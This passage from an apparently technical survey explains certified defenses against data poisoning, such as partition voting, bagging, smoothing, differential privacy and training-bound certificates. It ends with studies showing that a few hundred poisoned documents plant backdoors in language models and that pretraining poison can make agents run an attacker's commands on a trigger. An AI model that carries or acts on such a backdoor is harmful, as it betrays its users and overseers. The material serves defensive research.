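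Neither result rules out detection in a particular case. A defender who knows that a hat doesn't turn a dog into a cat can check how the network reacts to hats. Manoj and Blum assume such knowledge when they give the defender the set of possible triggers. Spectral signatures depend instead on the assumption that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups inside the network. An attacker can violate this assumption without weakening the backdoor much.

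Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, which is harder to break. A feature is any yes-or-no property of an input. Let g(k) be the average performance, on examples with the feature, of networks trained on random subsets of the data that contain k other such examples. The feature's strength at k is g(k + 1) − g(k), the gain from adding one more such example. A backdoor that works must be strong at some k, because networks do badly on the poisoned examples when the training data contains no poison and well when it contains all of it.

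A natural feature might still be stronger than the planted backdoor. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that such a feature would itself make a more effective backdoor, so the defender has no reason to single out the planted one. The defender's task is then to find the feature an attacker could best exploit, rather than the one the attacker planted. A defender who accepts this reasoning may delete genuine pictures of tennis balls and leave a weaker, planted backdoor in place.

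To find the strongest feature, Khaddaj and colleagues fit a linear formula for each training example. The formula predicts the network's performance on that example based on which other examples are in the training set. Its weights estimate how much training on each of the other examples improves that performance. Training on one poisoned example improves performance on the others, so the weights between poisoned examples form a block with an unusually large sum. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the best such block consists of exactly the poisoned examples if the trigger is the strongest feature by a large enough margin relative to the formulas' error. Finding the best block is NP-hard, so in practice they use a local search, which the theorem doesn't cover.

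In one of the eight attacks tested on CIFAR-10, the assumption at first failed because there was too much poison. A random half of the data already contained enough to teach the network the trigger, so adding one more poisoned example made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Using random subsets of 30% of the data solved the problem, but a defender wouldn't know in advance which size to use.

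The table gives the accuracy on triggered images after each defense, where a network without a backdoor would score about 86%.

| Poison | Labels | No defense | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Khaddaj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | wrong | 20% | 31% | 20% | 85% |
| 5% | wrong | 13% | 14% | not reported | 83% |
| 1.5% | wrong | 50% | 78% | 45% | 84% |
| 5% | wrong | 11% | 13% | not reported | 84% |
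| 1.5% | correct | 76% | 85% | 81% | 84% |
| 5% | correct | 42% | 86% | 51% | 85% |
| 5% | correct | 72% | 83% | 77% | 84% |
| 10% | correct | 52% | 72% | 52% | 85% |

SPECTRE did worse than the original method in all six settings that had results for both, the opposite of what Hayase and colleagues found. The two groups used different networks and attacks, so the advantage of robust whitening may depend on such details. The defense of Khaddaj and colleagues worked in all eight settings and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 2 to 3 points. However, each experiment required training 100,000 small networks, which would be infeasible with large models.

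## Certificates from voting over separate parts of the data

A filter works only if poisoned examples differ from clean ones in some way it can measure. A defender who controls training can instead limit how many votes any single example can influence. Hanneke and colleagues used this kind of voting to bound the average success of targeted attacks. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned voting into a practical defense that provides a certificate with each prediction. The defense works with neural networks and requires no assumptions about the clean data or the poison.

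### Deep Partition Aggregation

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) has three steps:

1. Assign each training example to one of k parts with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the example into a number. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. For a new input, return the label that gets the most votes from the k models. In a tie, return the label that comes first in a fixed list.

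The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the defender instead assigned examples to parts in rotation, one extra example at the front would move all the others to new parts and could change every model. Training must also be deterministic, so that the same part always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples within each part and fix the random seed.

To prove the certificate, suppose label c wins with n(c) votes and another label c′ has n(c′). The attacker inserts or deletes r examples. Each change affects one part, so at least k − r parts stay the same and their models vote as before. At worst, the other r models all switch from c to c′, which narrows the gap by 2r votes. Label c still wins if, for every c′,

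r ≤ (n(c) − n(c′) − t)/2,

where t is 1 if c′ comes before c in the list, and 0 otherwise. The certificate is the largest whole number r that meets this condition.

For example, CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so with 250 parts each model trains on about 200. Suppose that for a photograph of a ship, 140 models vote "ship", 60 vote "plane" and 50 vote for other labels. "Plane" comes before "ship" in the list and so wins ties, which makes the certificate (140 − 60 − 1)/2 = 39.5, rounded down to 39. After 39 changes, "ship" still wins by at least 101 to 99, but a 40th change could produce a tie. If the votes for the two labels were swapped, "plane" would win and ties would go in its favor, so the certificate would be 40. No certificate can exceed k/2, which is 125 here.

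Altering an image counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may hash to a different part. A certificate of 39 therefore covers 39 added images or 19 altered ones. The hash doesn't have to be secret, because the proof already covers an attacker who affects a different part with every change.

The defender normally has only the poisoned data, but the proof also works from the poisoned data back to the clean data. If the certificate computed from the poisoned data is 39, and the attacker made at most 39 changes, the clean data would have given the same label. However, each change can lower the certificate by one, so an input's certificate on clean data must be at least 78 to guarantee a certificate of 39 after 39 changes.

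### Inputs with a trigger

DPA's certificates, like any certificates of stability, also cover inputs with a trigger. If an attacker made at most r changes to the training data and these altered the predicted label of a triggered message, the certificate for that prediction must be below r. A defender who distrusts predictions with certificates below r will therefore catch the altered prediction without knowing the trigger.

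The certificate has to be computed for the triggered message itself, because the same message without the trigger may get quite different votes. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not work on a cleanly trained model. Khaddaj and colleagues' tennis ball trigger did work on a cleanly trained model. With such a trigger, the prediction could have a high certificate and still be wrong.

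### Certifying that a prediction is correct

DPA's certificates show only that a prediction is stable. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) describes a learner that certifies correctness. It gives each label with a level η, and guarantees that the label is correct if the attacker altered at most a fraction η of the training set and the true function belongs to the learner's hypothesis class.

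Suppose a spam filter has 10,000 training messages and must classify a new one. The learner finds the function with the fewest training errors among those that call the new message "spam", and then among those that call it "not spam". Say the first makes 100 errors and the second makes 600. The true function is wrong only on messages the attacker altered, so if the new message were really "not spam", the attacker must have altered at least 600 messages. The learner can therefore answer "spam" with a guarantee that holds if the attacker altered at most 599 messages (η = 5.99%). If the two error counts are equal, it gives no guarantee. An ordinary ERM algorithm can do both searches. For each search, the learner adds 10,001 copies of the new message with the required label to the training set, which forces ERM to get that message right.

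Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner can give this guarantee for more inputs. Suppose another function disagrees with the true one on the new message and on at most a fraction 2η of the training set. The attacker can then hide which function is true by relabeling half of the training messages on which the two disagree, as in the newsletter example for bounded contamination.

Correctness certificates at level η are thus possible only for inputs on which all functions within 2η of the truth agree. For linear separators in d dimensions, with inputs spread evenly over a ball, the share of such inputs is at least 1 − π√d(2η + ε). With η = 1% and ε = 0.1%, this bound is about 80% in 9 dimensions and reaches zero at around 230 dimensions.

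A small class of functions may not contain the true one, but a large class may fit the training set whichever label the new message has. A neural network that can memorize the training set and the new message makes no errors in either search, so the learner never gives a guarantee. For networks this flexible, defenders can only certify stability and have to measure correctness separately on test data. Levine and Feizi report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the vote labels correctly with a certificate of at least a given size.

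### The cost in accuracy

Using more parts raises the maximum certificate, k/2, but leaves each model with less data. Levine and Feizi tested DPA on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of 43 types of German traffic signs. The last column shows the certificate that half of all test images meet or exceed while also being labeled correctly.

| Data set | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
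|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 45% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

Voting works well on MNIST. Models trained on 20 digits each are wrong half the time, but their vote is right on 93% of test images, and the median certificate covers changes equal to 0.85% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, the best median certificate covers only 0.018%, and the vote is much less accurate than a network trained on all the data. Tran and colleagues' networks, which had a different design, were right on 92% to 93% of test images, at least 22 points more than the vote over 50 parts.

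The best number of parts depends on how many changes the defender expects. On CIFAR-10, 50 parts give a higher median certificate than 250. But the certified accuracy at 20 changes is 19% with 50 parts and 34% with 250, because 20 is close to 25, the most changes that 50 parts can certify against.

If the attacker can only flip labels, the defender can trust the images. Every model can then use features learned from all of the images, and the defender needs to split up only the labels. With 1,000 parts, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 45% to 89%, and the median certificate was 392 flipped labels.

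Levine and Feizi took this to its limit with a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. They first sorted the 13,007 unlabeled training images into two clusters. They then treated each label as its own part, in effect one vote on which cluster contained the 1s. The certified accuracy was 95.5% even with 5,952 flipped labels, or 45.8% of the total.

### Finite Aggregation and run-off elections

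DPA's proof assumes that every changed example takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, get a tighter bound by training several models on each example. They hash the data into kd pieces and train kd models on d pieces each, so that every piece goes into d models. Each model still trains on about 1/k of the data.

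With k = 50 and d = 16, there are 800 models, and one poisoned image can affect 16 of them, the same share of the vote as one model in 50. But the defender can now check how those 16 models vote. Suppose 9 vote "ship", 5 vote "plane" and 2 vote for something else. If the attacker turns them all to "plane", the lead of "ship" over "plane" shrinks by 2 × 9 + 2 = 20 votes. DPA's proof would assume the worst case for 16 models, which is 32 votes. To compute the certificate, the defender adds up the reductions from the most harmful pieces of data until the lead is gone.

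With d = 32, Finite Aggregation raised certified accuracy by up to 3.1 points on MNIST, 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on GTSRB, and kept accuracy on clean data about the same. But it takes d times as much training. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) reports that training for CIFAR-10 with k = 250 took about 3 hours for DPA and 47 for Finite Aggregation with d = 16.

A two-round vote improves the certificates without extra training. The first round selects the two labels with the most votes. Each model gives a score to every label, so in the second round every model can vote for whichever of the two it scores higher, including the models that voted for neither in the first round.

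In the ship example, 50 of the 250 models voted for neither "ship" nor "plane". If 40 of them rank "ship" above "plane", "ship" wins the second round by 180 to 70, and the attacker needs 55 changes to reverse that result. The attacker could also try to eliminate "ship" in the first round, which requires two labels to overtake it. If "truck" came third with 20 votes, this would take 67 changes. Or the attacker could try to replace "plane" in the second round with a label that does better against "ship". If no such label exists, the prediction survives 54 changes, compared with 39 under DPA.

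Adding a run-off to DPA raised certified accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points on MNIST, 3.1 on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on GTSRB. The run-off slightly lowers accuracy on clean data, because the second round includes models that are unreliable on the given input. It would not help a spam filter, because with only two labels there are no unused votes.

Rezaei and colleagues also tested a "boosted" DPA, which trains d networks on each part with different random seeds and averages their scores to determine that part's vote. The table shows certified accuracy, with d = 16 for every method except plain DPA.

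| Data set | Parts (k) | Changes | DPA | Finite Aggregation | Finite Aggregation with run-off | Boosted DPA with run-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 100 | 92.1% | 92.8% | 92.8% | 92.7% |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 400 | 61.8% | 62.4% | 65.3% | 69.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 5 | 58.1% | 60.6% | 61.7% | 61.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 20 | 19.4% | 19.9% | 22.1% | 27.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 10 | 44.3% | 46.5% | 48.3% | 46.9% |
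| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 50 | 13.6% | 15.8% | 20.5% | 19.8% |
| GTSRB | 50 | 5 | 82.3% | 82.7% | 82.6% | 83.7% |
| GTSRB | 50 | 15 | 64.1% | 63.8% | 65.5% | 70.6% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 25 | 17.2% | 18.9% | 22.3% | 24.6% |

Rezaei and colleagues report a gain of almost 28 points over Finite Aggregation on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, d = 32 and 20 changes. This is the largest gain they report, and it may not be typical. Going from 16 to 32 networks per part raised the boosted method's certified accuracy from 27.5% to 47.6% there, but hardly made a difference on GTSRB.

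### The lethal dose conjecture

Better voting may only help up to a limit. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjecture that if the best possible learner needs n clean examples to label a given input correctly, then no defense with N training examples can tolerate more than on the order of N/n changes to the training data and still label that input correctly.

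More precisely, let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner gives the right label with at least a fixed probability, such as 95%. The conjecture is that an attacker who knows the clean distribution can reduce any learner's chance of giving the right label to that of a random guess, using on the order of N/n insertions and deletions on average. It excludes learners that favor some label regardless of the data.

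Wang and colleagues prove this for two simple tasks. In the first, the learner can only memorize the labels of m unrelated inputs. It needs on the order of m examples before it is likely to have seen a given input. A training set of N examples contains about N/m copies of that input, so the attacker has to change only about N/m examples. In the second, the learner already knows how to sort inputs into m groups and must learn which of m labels belongs to each group. It again needs on the order of m examples, and the attacker has to change only about 1/m of the data.

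Wang and colleagues also give a general argument. Suppose two distributions, U and V, could each have produced the clean data, and the input has a different label under each. Let δ be their total variation distance, the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ examples to tell U from V. An attacker can make a sample from U look like one from V by changing a fraction δ of its examples. If n is about 1/δ, the attacker needs about N/n changes, as conjectured. Wang and colleagues apply the argument to classes that follow normal distributions with different centers.

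However, the argument shows only that n is at least on the order of 1/δ, and with noisy labels n can be much larger. Suppose 55% of users label a newsletter as spam. A learner needs about 270 labels to identify the majority opinion with 95% probability. With a million labels, N/n is about 3,700. But if each label is its own part, DPA gives a certificate of (550,000 − 450,000)/2 = 50,000. If only 50.5% of users label the newsletter as spam, N/n falls to about 37, while the certificate is still 5,000. The conjecture therefore seems too pessimistic for noisy labels, at least as stated.

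Where the conjecture holds, DPA is optimal up to a constant factor. If DPA splits N examples into N/n parts of n examples each and trains the most data-efficient learner on each part, most of the models are right. The attacker must then spoil a fixed share of the parts, as in Hanneke and colleagues' voting argument, which takes on the order of N/n changes. Finite Aggregation and run-offs can improve only the constant. Larger gains would require learners that need less data.

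Wang and colleagues tested this by giving the base models better data augmentation, which means training them on altered copies of their images. On CIFAR-10, the models then needed only half the data to be as accurate as before. The defender could therefore split the training data into twice as many parts, and the vote tolerated about twice as many changes at a similar certified accuracy. On GTSRB, the models needed only a quarter to a third of the data, and the number of changes the vote tolerated more than tripled.

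The conjecture concerns attacks on one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that considering inputs separately overestimates an attacker who wants many errors at once, since different test inputs may require different poison. Certified accuracy also overestimates such an attacker, because it lets the attacker choose a new set of changes, up to the full limit, for each test image. For DPA on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, the certified accuracy at one change is 67.9%. If the attacker must use the same single change against all test images, at least 68.8% are still classified correctly.

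### Certified and measured robustness

Wang and Feizi applied DPA to a larger problem, 1.28 million ImageNet photographs with 1,000 labels, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. They limited the computation by making each network narrower. The computation a wide network needs grows with the square of its width, so k networks with their width divided by √k need about as much as one full-width network. In practice, training 16 narrow networks took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for a single full-width one, but labeling 50,000 images took up to eight times as long.

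The loss of accuracy was a bigger problem. A single network was right on 52.5% of test images, a vote over 3 parts on 35.9%, and a vote over 16 parts on 18.3%. With 16 parts, no certificate can exceed 8 changes in 1.28 million images. A single model trained on a sixteenth of the data was right 10.9% of the time, so voting did little to make up for weak models. Wang and Feizi therefore suggest using at most N/n parts, where N is the size of the data set and n is the number of examples one model needs to reach the desired accuracy. The lethal dose conjecture uses the same ratio.

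Wang and Feizi also tested DPA against actual backdoors. They pasted a black square onto random training images and changed their labels. DPA substantially reduced the attack's success when there were 32 to 64 poisoned images with a 16-pixel-wide square, or 1,281 to 3,843 with a single-pixel square. Both ranges are far above the certified limit.

One reason for the difference is that the proof assumes a single poisoned image can change a model's vote, while in practice it may take many. Splitting the data also reduces the number of poisoned images each model trains on. If 1,281 poisoned images fall at random into 16 parts, each model trains on about 80. The poisoned share η stays the same, but at a given η these attacks work less well on smaller training sets. This fits the earlier finding that a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. An attacker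 who could direct the poison to particular parts might do better than these random attacks.

A certificate is also of little use if a simpler model has a better one. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, when an attacker can change labels or add and remove links. On one citation graph, splitting the links into more than 50 parts left almost none in each, and the models did about as well as a network that ignores links. Changing links has no effect on such a network, so its certificate against link changes is unlimited. A vote is useful there only if its certified accuracy is higher than that network's ordinary accuracy.

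Splitting the labels into 80 parts also reduced accuracy on the same graph, from 79% to about 40%. Gosch and colleagues restored most of it by having each part's model predict missing labels and then train on its own predictions. They added missing links the same way. Each model still depends only on the labels or links in its own part, so a single insertion, deletion or flipped label affects only one vote and the proof holds. Accuracy typically rose to between 70% and 80%, and certified accuracy fell more slowly as the number of changes grew.

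## Certificates from random subsampling and from bounding the training run

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) trains each model on a separate part of the data, so one poisoned example can corrupt only one vote. Bagging, a standard technique that trains each model on a small random sample of the data, can have a similar effect. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) derives how much poison the resulting vote can tolerate.

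### Bagging

Each model trains on k examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the n training examples. If the attacker has altered r of the n, a sample contains none of them with probability (1 − r/n)^k. Models trained on samples without poison vote as they would have on clean data. At worst, all the others switch from the winning label to the runner-up. The winner therefore stays ahead if its lead, as a share of all votes, is greater than

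2 · (1 − (1 − r/n)^k).

The certificate is the largest r that meets this condition.

Suppose a defender trains 1,000 models on MNIST, each on a random sample of 100 of the 60,000 digits, and 950 of them classify a test image as a 7 and 50 as a 1. The proof concerns the vote over all possible samples, which the 1,000 models only estimate. Jia and colleagues therefore replace the observed 95% with a lower limit of 90.1%, and the observed 5% with an upper limit of 9.9%. With the resulting lead of 80.2 points, the certificate covers 306 altered images, or 0.51% of the training set. If the defender knew the true shares were 95% and 5%, it would cover 357.

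The limits are set so that, with probability at least 99.9%, the certificates for all 10,000 test images are valid at once. The remaining risk, at most 0.1%, comes from an unlucky draw of samples, and no attack can increase it unless the attacker can predict the draw. An attacker who could predict it might alter the 100 images that the defender will draw most often and so reach about half of the models, compared with about 15% for an attacker who alters 100 images without being able to predict the draw.

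The sample size k plays the same role as the number of parts in DPA. Larger samples make each model more accurate but are more likely to include poison. Even a unanimous vote can't give a certificate once half of the samples contain poison, which limits certificates to 414 images in this example. For CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues used samples of 500 out of 50,000 images, which lowers the limit to 69.

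On MNIST, bagging with samples of 100 had a certified accuracy of 91.1% for 100 changes. DPA with 1,200 parts reached 92.1% for the same number, but DPA counts an altered image as two changes, while bagging counts it as one. Jia and colleagues also proved that no one can certify a larger number of changes from the vote shares alone. For any larger number, some learning algorithm would produce the same votes on clean data, but its winning label would lose or tie after that many changes.

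### Adding noise to the data

A defender can also add random noise to the training data instead of leaving examples out. In this method, called randomized smoothing, the defender trains many models on noisy copies of the data and has them vote. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's changes, the noisy versions of the clean and poisoned data look almost the same, so the votes must be almost the same too. One version flips labels at random and certifies against an attacker who flips labels. *RAB* (2020) adds noise to the training inputs and certifies against backdoors.

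The noise has to grow with the number of poisoned examples. Suppose the attacker moves each of m images by a distance of at most 1, where distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The whole data set then moves by up to √m. If 95% of the models vote for one of two labels, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the prediction is safe as long as this distance is below 1.64σ. So σ must be above 0.61 for one poisoned image and above 6.1 for 100. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise at the higher level hides the picture. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) had already concluded that such methods were possible in theory but had limited effectiveness.

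Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, sample the training data first and then add noise, so that only the few poisoned images in each sample matter. Their certificates can be larger than those from bagging, which assumes the attacker controls a model's vote if its sample contains even one poisoned image. With noise of σ = 0.5, an image moved by a distance of 1 can change a model's vote with probability at most 68%. At a distance of 2, the limit rises to 95%, and the noise hardly helps. On MNIST, their certificates were much larger than those from bagging when the attacker could move images by at most 1, but nearly the same when the limit was 2.

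They also tested backdoors on the task of telling 1s from 7s, with the trigger and the changes to training images each limited to a distance of 1. At η = 2%, the certified accuracy was over 45%, while RAB could certify nothing beyond η = 0.5%. Adding noise to the labels too improved on bagging only for tasks with two classes. Noise in the labels does more harm than noise in the pixels because the learner has only the labels to show it what to learn.

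### Differential privacy

Differential privacy was designed to protect the people whose data a model learns from. It requires randomized training in which changing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^L, apart from a small additional probability δ. The usual way to train a network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, which limits the size of each example's gradient and adds noise to the sum.

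The same property limits poisoning, but the guarantee weakens quickly because r changes can multiply probabilities by e^(rL). Jia and colleagues tested it on the 1s and 7s with L = 0.3. Ignoring δ, a model that is right 99% of the time on clean data would be right at least 73% of the time after one change and at least 22% after five. After 50 changes, the guarantee is practically zero. On this task, bagging certified 96.95% accuracy for 50 changes, while a smoothing method that randomly flipped pixels and labels certified none.

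*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) describes a training algorithm by a curve that gives the smallest possible δ for every L, because a single pair of L and δ doesn't describe it fully. Using the whole curve gives larger certificates for DP-SGD than an earlier analysis did. These curves are also easy to combine, so a defender can add noise to the test input and compute one certificate that covers both the noise and the randomness in training. The paper does this for DP-SGD and DPA.

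Such a joint certificate guarantees the label that a cleanly trained model would give to the input without the trigger, provided the trigger is small. DPA and RAB by themselves guarantee only the label that the clean model would give to the input with the trigger, which doesn't help if the trigger makes that model misclassify the input too.

| Method | Changes to the training data it covers | Does it also cover a small trigger in the test input? |
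|---|---|---|
| Bagging | Any r examples added, deleted or altered | No |
| Smoothing over labels | r flipped labels | No |
| RAB | Small changes to existing inputs | No |
| Rose and Oprea | r altered examples, with or without a limit on each change | Yes, with noise on the test input |
| DP-SGD | Any r examples added, deleted or altered | Yes, with noise on the test input |

### Enclosing every model that poisoned data could produce

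Most of these defenses need hundreds or thousands of models, and all of them change how the defender trains. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) certifies a single model trained in close to the ordinary way. The method tracks lower and upper limits for every weight throughout training, and these limits hold for any attack within a stated budget. If every combination of weights within the final limits gives a test input the same label, the prediction has a certificate.

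Each training step uses a batch of examples, and the method updates the limits as follows:

1. For every example in the batch, find the lowest and highest gradient that any weights within the current limits could produce.
2. For every weight, find the lowest and highest average gradient that the attacker could cause by replacing r examples in the batch.
3. Move the lower limit of each weight as if the highest gradient had occurred, and the upper limit as if the lowest had.

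If a poisoned example can be anything, its gradient could be arbitrarily large, so the defender has to cap the size of every gradient, both in training and in calculating the certificate. The certificate is deterministic, but it holds only for one choice of starting weights, order of examples and settings such as the learning rate.

A model with a single weight w shows why the limits move apart. Every clean example has the loss w²/2, so its gradient is w, and training starts at the best value, w = 0. The attacker replaces one of the 100 examples in each batch, training clips each example's gradient to between −1 and 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The poison can therefore push w by up to 0.001 per step. The clean examples pull w back as it moves away from zero, so it stays within about 0.01 of zero.

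The method does not account for this pull because step 3 combines the highest weight with the lowest gradient, although the highest weight actually comes with the highest gradient. The clean examples then seem to push w further out, so the limits grow by about 10% per step, plus the 0.001 from the poison. They reach ±0.016 after 10 steps and ±1.1 after 50, which is more than 100 times the true range.

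The limits are even looser when there are many weights, because the method chooses the r most harmful examples separately for each weight, while a real attacker has to use the same examples for all of them. The method also allows r replacements in every batch, even if the attacker has only r in total. Larger batches and shorter training runs make the limits tighter, and larger networks make them looser.

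The calculation usually less than doubles the training time, so Sosnin and colleagues could apply it to fairly realistic tasks. In one, a network with a single hidden layer of 50 neurons predicted household electricity use. For MNIST, they reduced each digit to 32 numbers and considered only flipped labels. Certificates took a few seconds, while a DPA ensemble of 3,000 models took about 20 hours, but the ensemble certified more in every case they tried.

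For larger networks, they certified only the fine-tuning of the final layers. In one test, a network that had learned to recognize abnormal retinal scans was fine-tuned on a type of abnormality it hadn't seen. About 600 of the 3,000 scans of the new type in each batch had to be mislabeled before the certified accuracy fell to the network's accuracy without fine-tuning. The guarantee against triggers was much weaker. Even with no poison, allowing changes of 0.009 per pixel in the test image brought the certified accuracy below 50%.

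### Exact certificates for small problems

The limits are much tighter if the defender analyzes the whole training run at once. Sosnin and colleagues tried this with 128 training examples, a model with 10 weights, and an attacker who could flip one label. The step-by-step method took 2 seconds, and its ranges for the 10 weights had a total width of 340. An exact calculation over the whole run took 54 minutes and reduced the total to 15.

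*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) extends the exact calculation to the model's errors on test data. It writes the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimization problem, in which some variables, such as whether the attacker changes a given example, can only be 0 or 1. The solver looks for the attack that causes the most test errors, and as it searches, it lowers an upper bound on the errors any attack could cause. When the best attack found reaches that bound, the defender knows exactly how robust the model is. The method is then both sound (all its guarantees are true) and complete (it finds every true guarantee). If time runs out first, the upper bound is still a valid certificate.

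The experiments used linear models and training sets of 80 to 320 examples. With 100 examples and a one-hour limit, the solver could prove which attack was worst only when at most five labels were flipped. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100 and 1.2 billion to choose six, and the problem is NP-hard in general. Approximate methods such as Abstract Gradient Training run much faster, but they certified an accuracy of 0% in all of these experiments. They need larger data sets, in which each poisoned example has less influence.

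### Exact certificates for very wide networks

A different simplification makes exact certificates against flipped labels feasible for data sets as large as CIFAR-10. As a neural network's layers get wider, training it becomes equivalent to a simpler method that compares the test input with each training example. This method measures similarity with the neural tangent kernel, which depends on the network's architecture but not on the labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) builds a certificate called ScaLabelCert on this equivalence.

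They train with a loss that penalizes errors so lightly that every training example gets the same weight, whatever the labels are. With two classes, the prediction is then the sign of

Σ yᵢQᵢ,

where yᵢ is the label of the i-th training example (+1 or −1) and Qᵢ is its similarity to the test input. Suppose the six terms of such a sum are 5, 4, 3, 2, −1 and −1, which add up to 12. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its term. Flipping the first label lowers the sum to 2, and flipping the second as well lowers it to −6, which changes the prediction. No single flip could have done this, so the certificate is exactly one flip. In general, the best attack is to flip the labels with the largest terms first, and finding it takes little more than sorting the list. A similar procedure works for more than two classes.

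On CIFAR-10, a single model of this kind kept some certified accuracy with up to 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set. DPA with 1,000 parts can certify at most 500 flips, because its proof assumes that one flipped label can change a model's vote.

With a certificate for each model in the vote, the defender can replace this assumption with the actual number of flips needed. Mohgaonkar and colleagues call the combined method EnsembleCert. Suppose the defender splits CIFAR-10 into 10 parts, eight models vote "ship" and two vote "plane", and "plane" wins ties. The attacker has to change three votes, so DPA gives a certificate of 2. If changing the votes of the three most vulnerable models takes 40, 55 and 70 flipped labels, the attacker needs 165 flips, and the certificate is 164.

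The new certificate can be much better than DPA's when there are few parts, but with many parts it is no better, because each model trains on so little data that flipping one label often changes its vote. The table shows the median certificate among correctly classified test images. The models use strong regularization, which limits the influence of any one label.

| Data set | Few parts | Many parts |
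|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 219 flips (10 parts) | 173 flips (1,000 parts) |
| MNIST | 356 flips (12 parts) | 82 flips (1,200 parts) |

In some of their tests, not splitting the data at all worked even better. On the 1s and 7s, a single model still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at a number of flips where the best ensemble's had fallen to zero.

Using more parts is sometimes better. With weak regularization, one flipped label can easily change a model's vote, and the median certificate on CIFAR-10 rose almost in proportion to the number of parts. Other models can also do better with many parts. Levine and Feizi's ensemble of 1,000 networks had a median certificate of 392 flipped labels on CIFAR-10, more than either ensemble in the table.

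The certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a network whose narrowest layer has w neurons, the output can differ from the theory by an amount on the order of ln(w)/√w, which is about 0.2 for a thousand neurons and 0.01 for a million. The network for CIFAR-10 was also very simple, with one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation, and its inputs were features that another network had learned from the unlabeled images. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who can alter the images.

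For networks of ordinary width, Mohgaonkar and colleagues used the certificates from Abstract Gradient Training in EnsembleCert instead. They had to repeat the calculation for each possible number of flips, so they tested only linear models and a few parts of CIFAR-10. Even with these looser certificates, the vote's certified accuracy was much higher than with DPA's proof.

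## What the guarantees are worth for language models

Researchers tested most of these defenses on image classifiers trained on at most about a million examples. In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict text from billions of documents, mostly web pages. Developers then fine-tune it on much smaller sets of example answers and human preferences. Anyone can publish a web page, so an attacker could plausibly get some documents into the pretraining data, but would be unlikely to control a fixed percentage of it.

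In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Alexandra Souly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of clean text. They ran each of the 24 configurations three times, producing 72 models.

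Poisoning 100 documents failed to implant the backdoor. Poisoning 250 implanted it in models of every size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. When Souly and colleagues used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

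Gibberish is an easy behavior to plant, and Anthropic notes that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviors. The experiments also didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors survive fine-tuning. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* by pretraining models on poisoned text, then using three stages of clean training to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the trigger made the largest agent (4 billion weights) issue the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 93% of prompts, compared with 13% for the smallest (600 million weights). Tests of ordinary ability did not reveal the backdoor.

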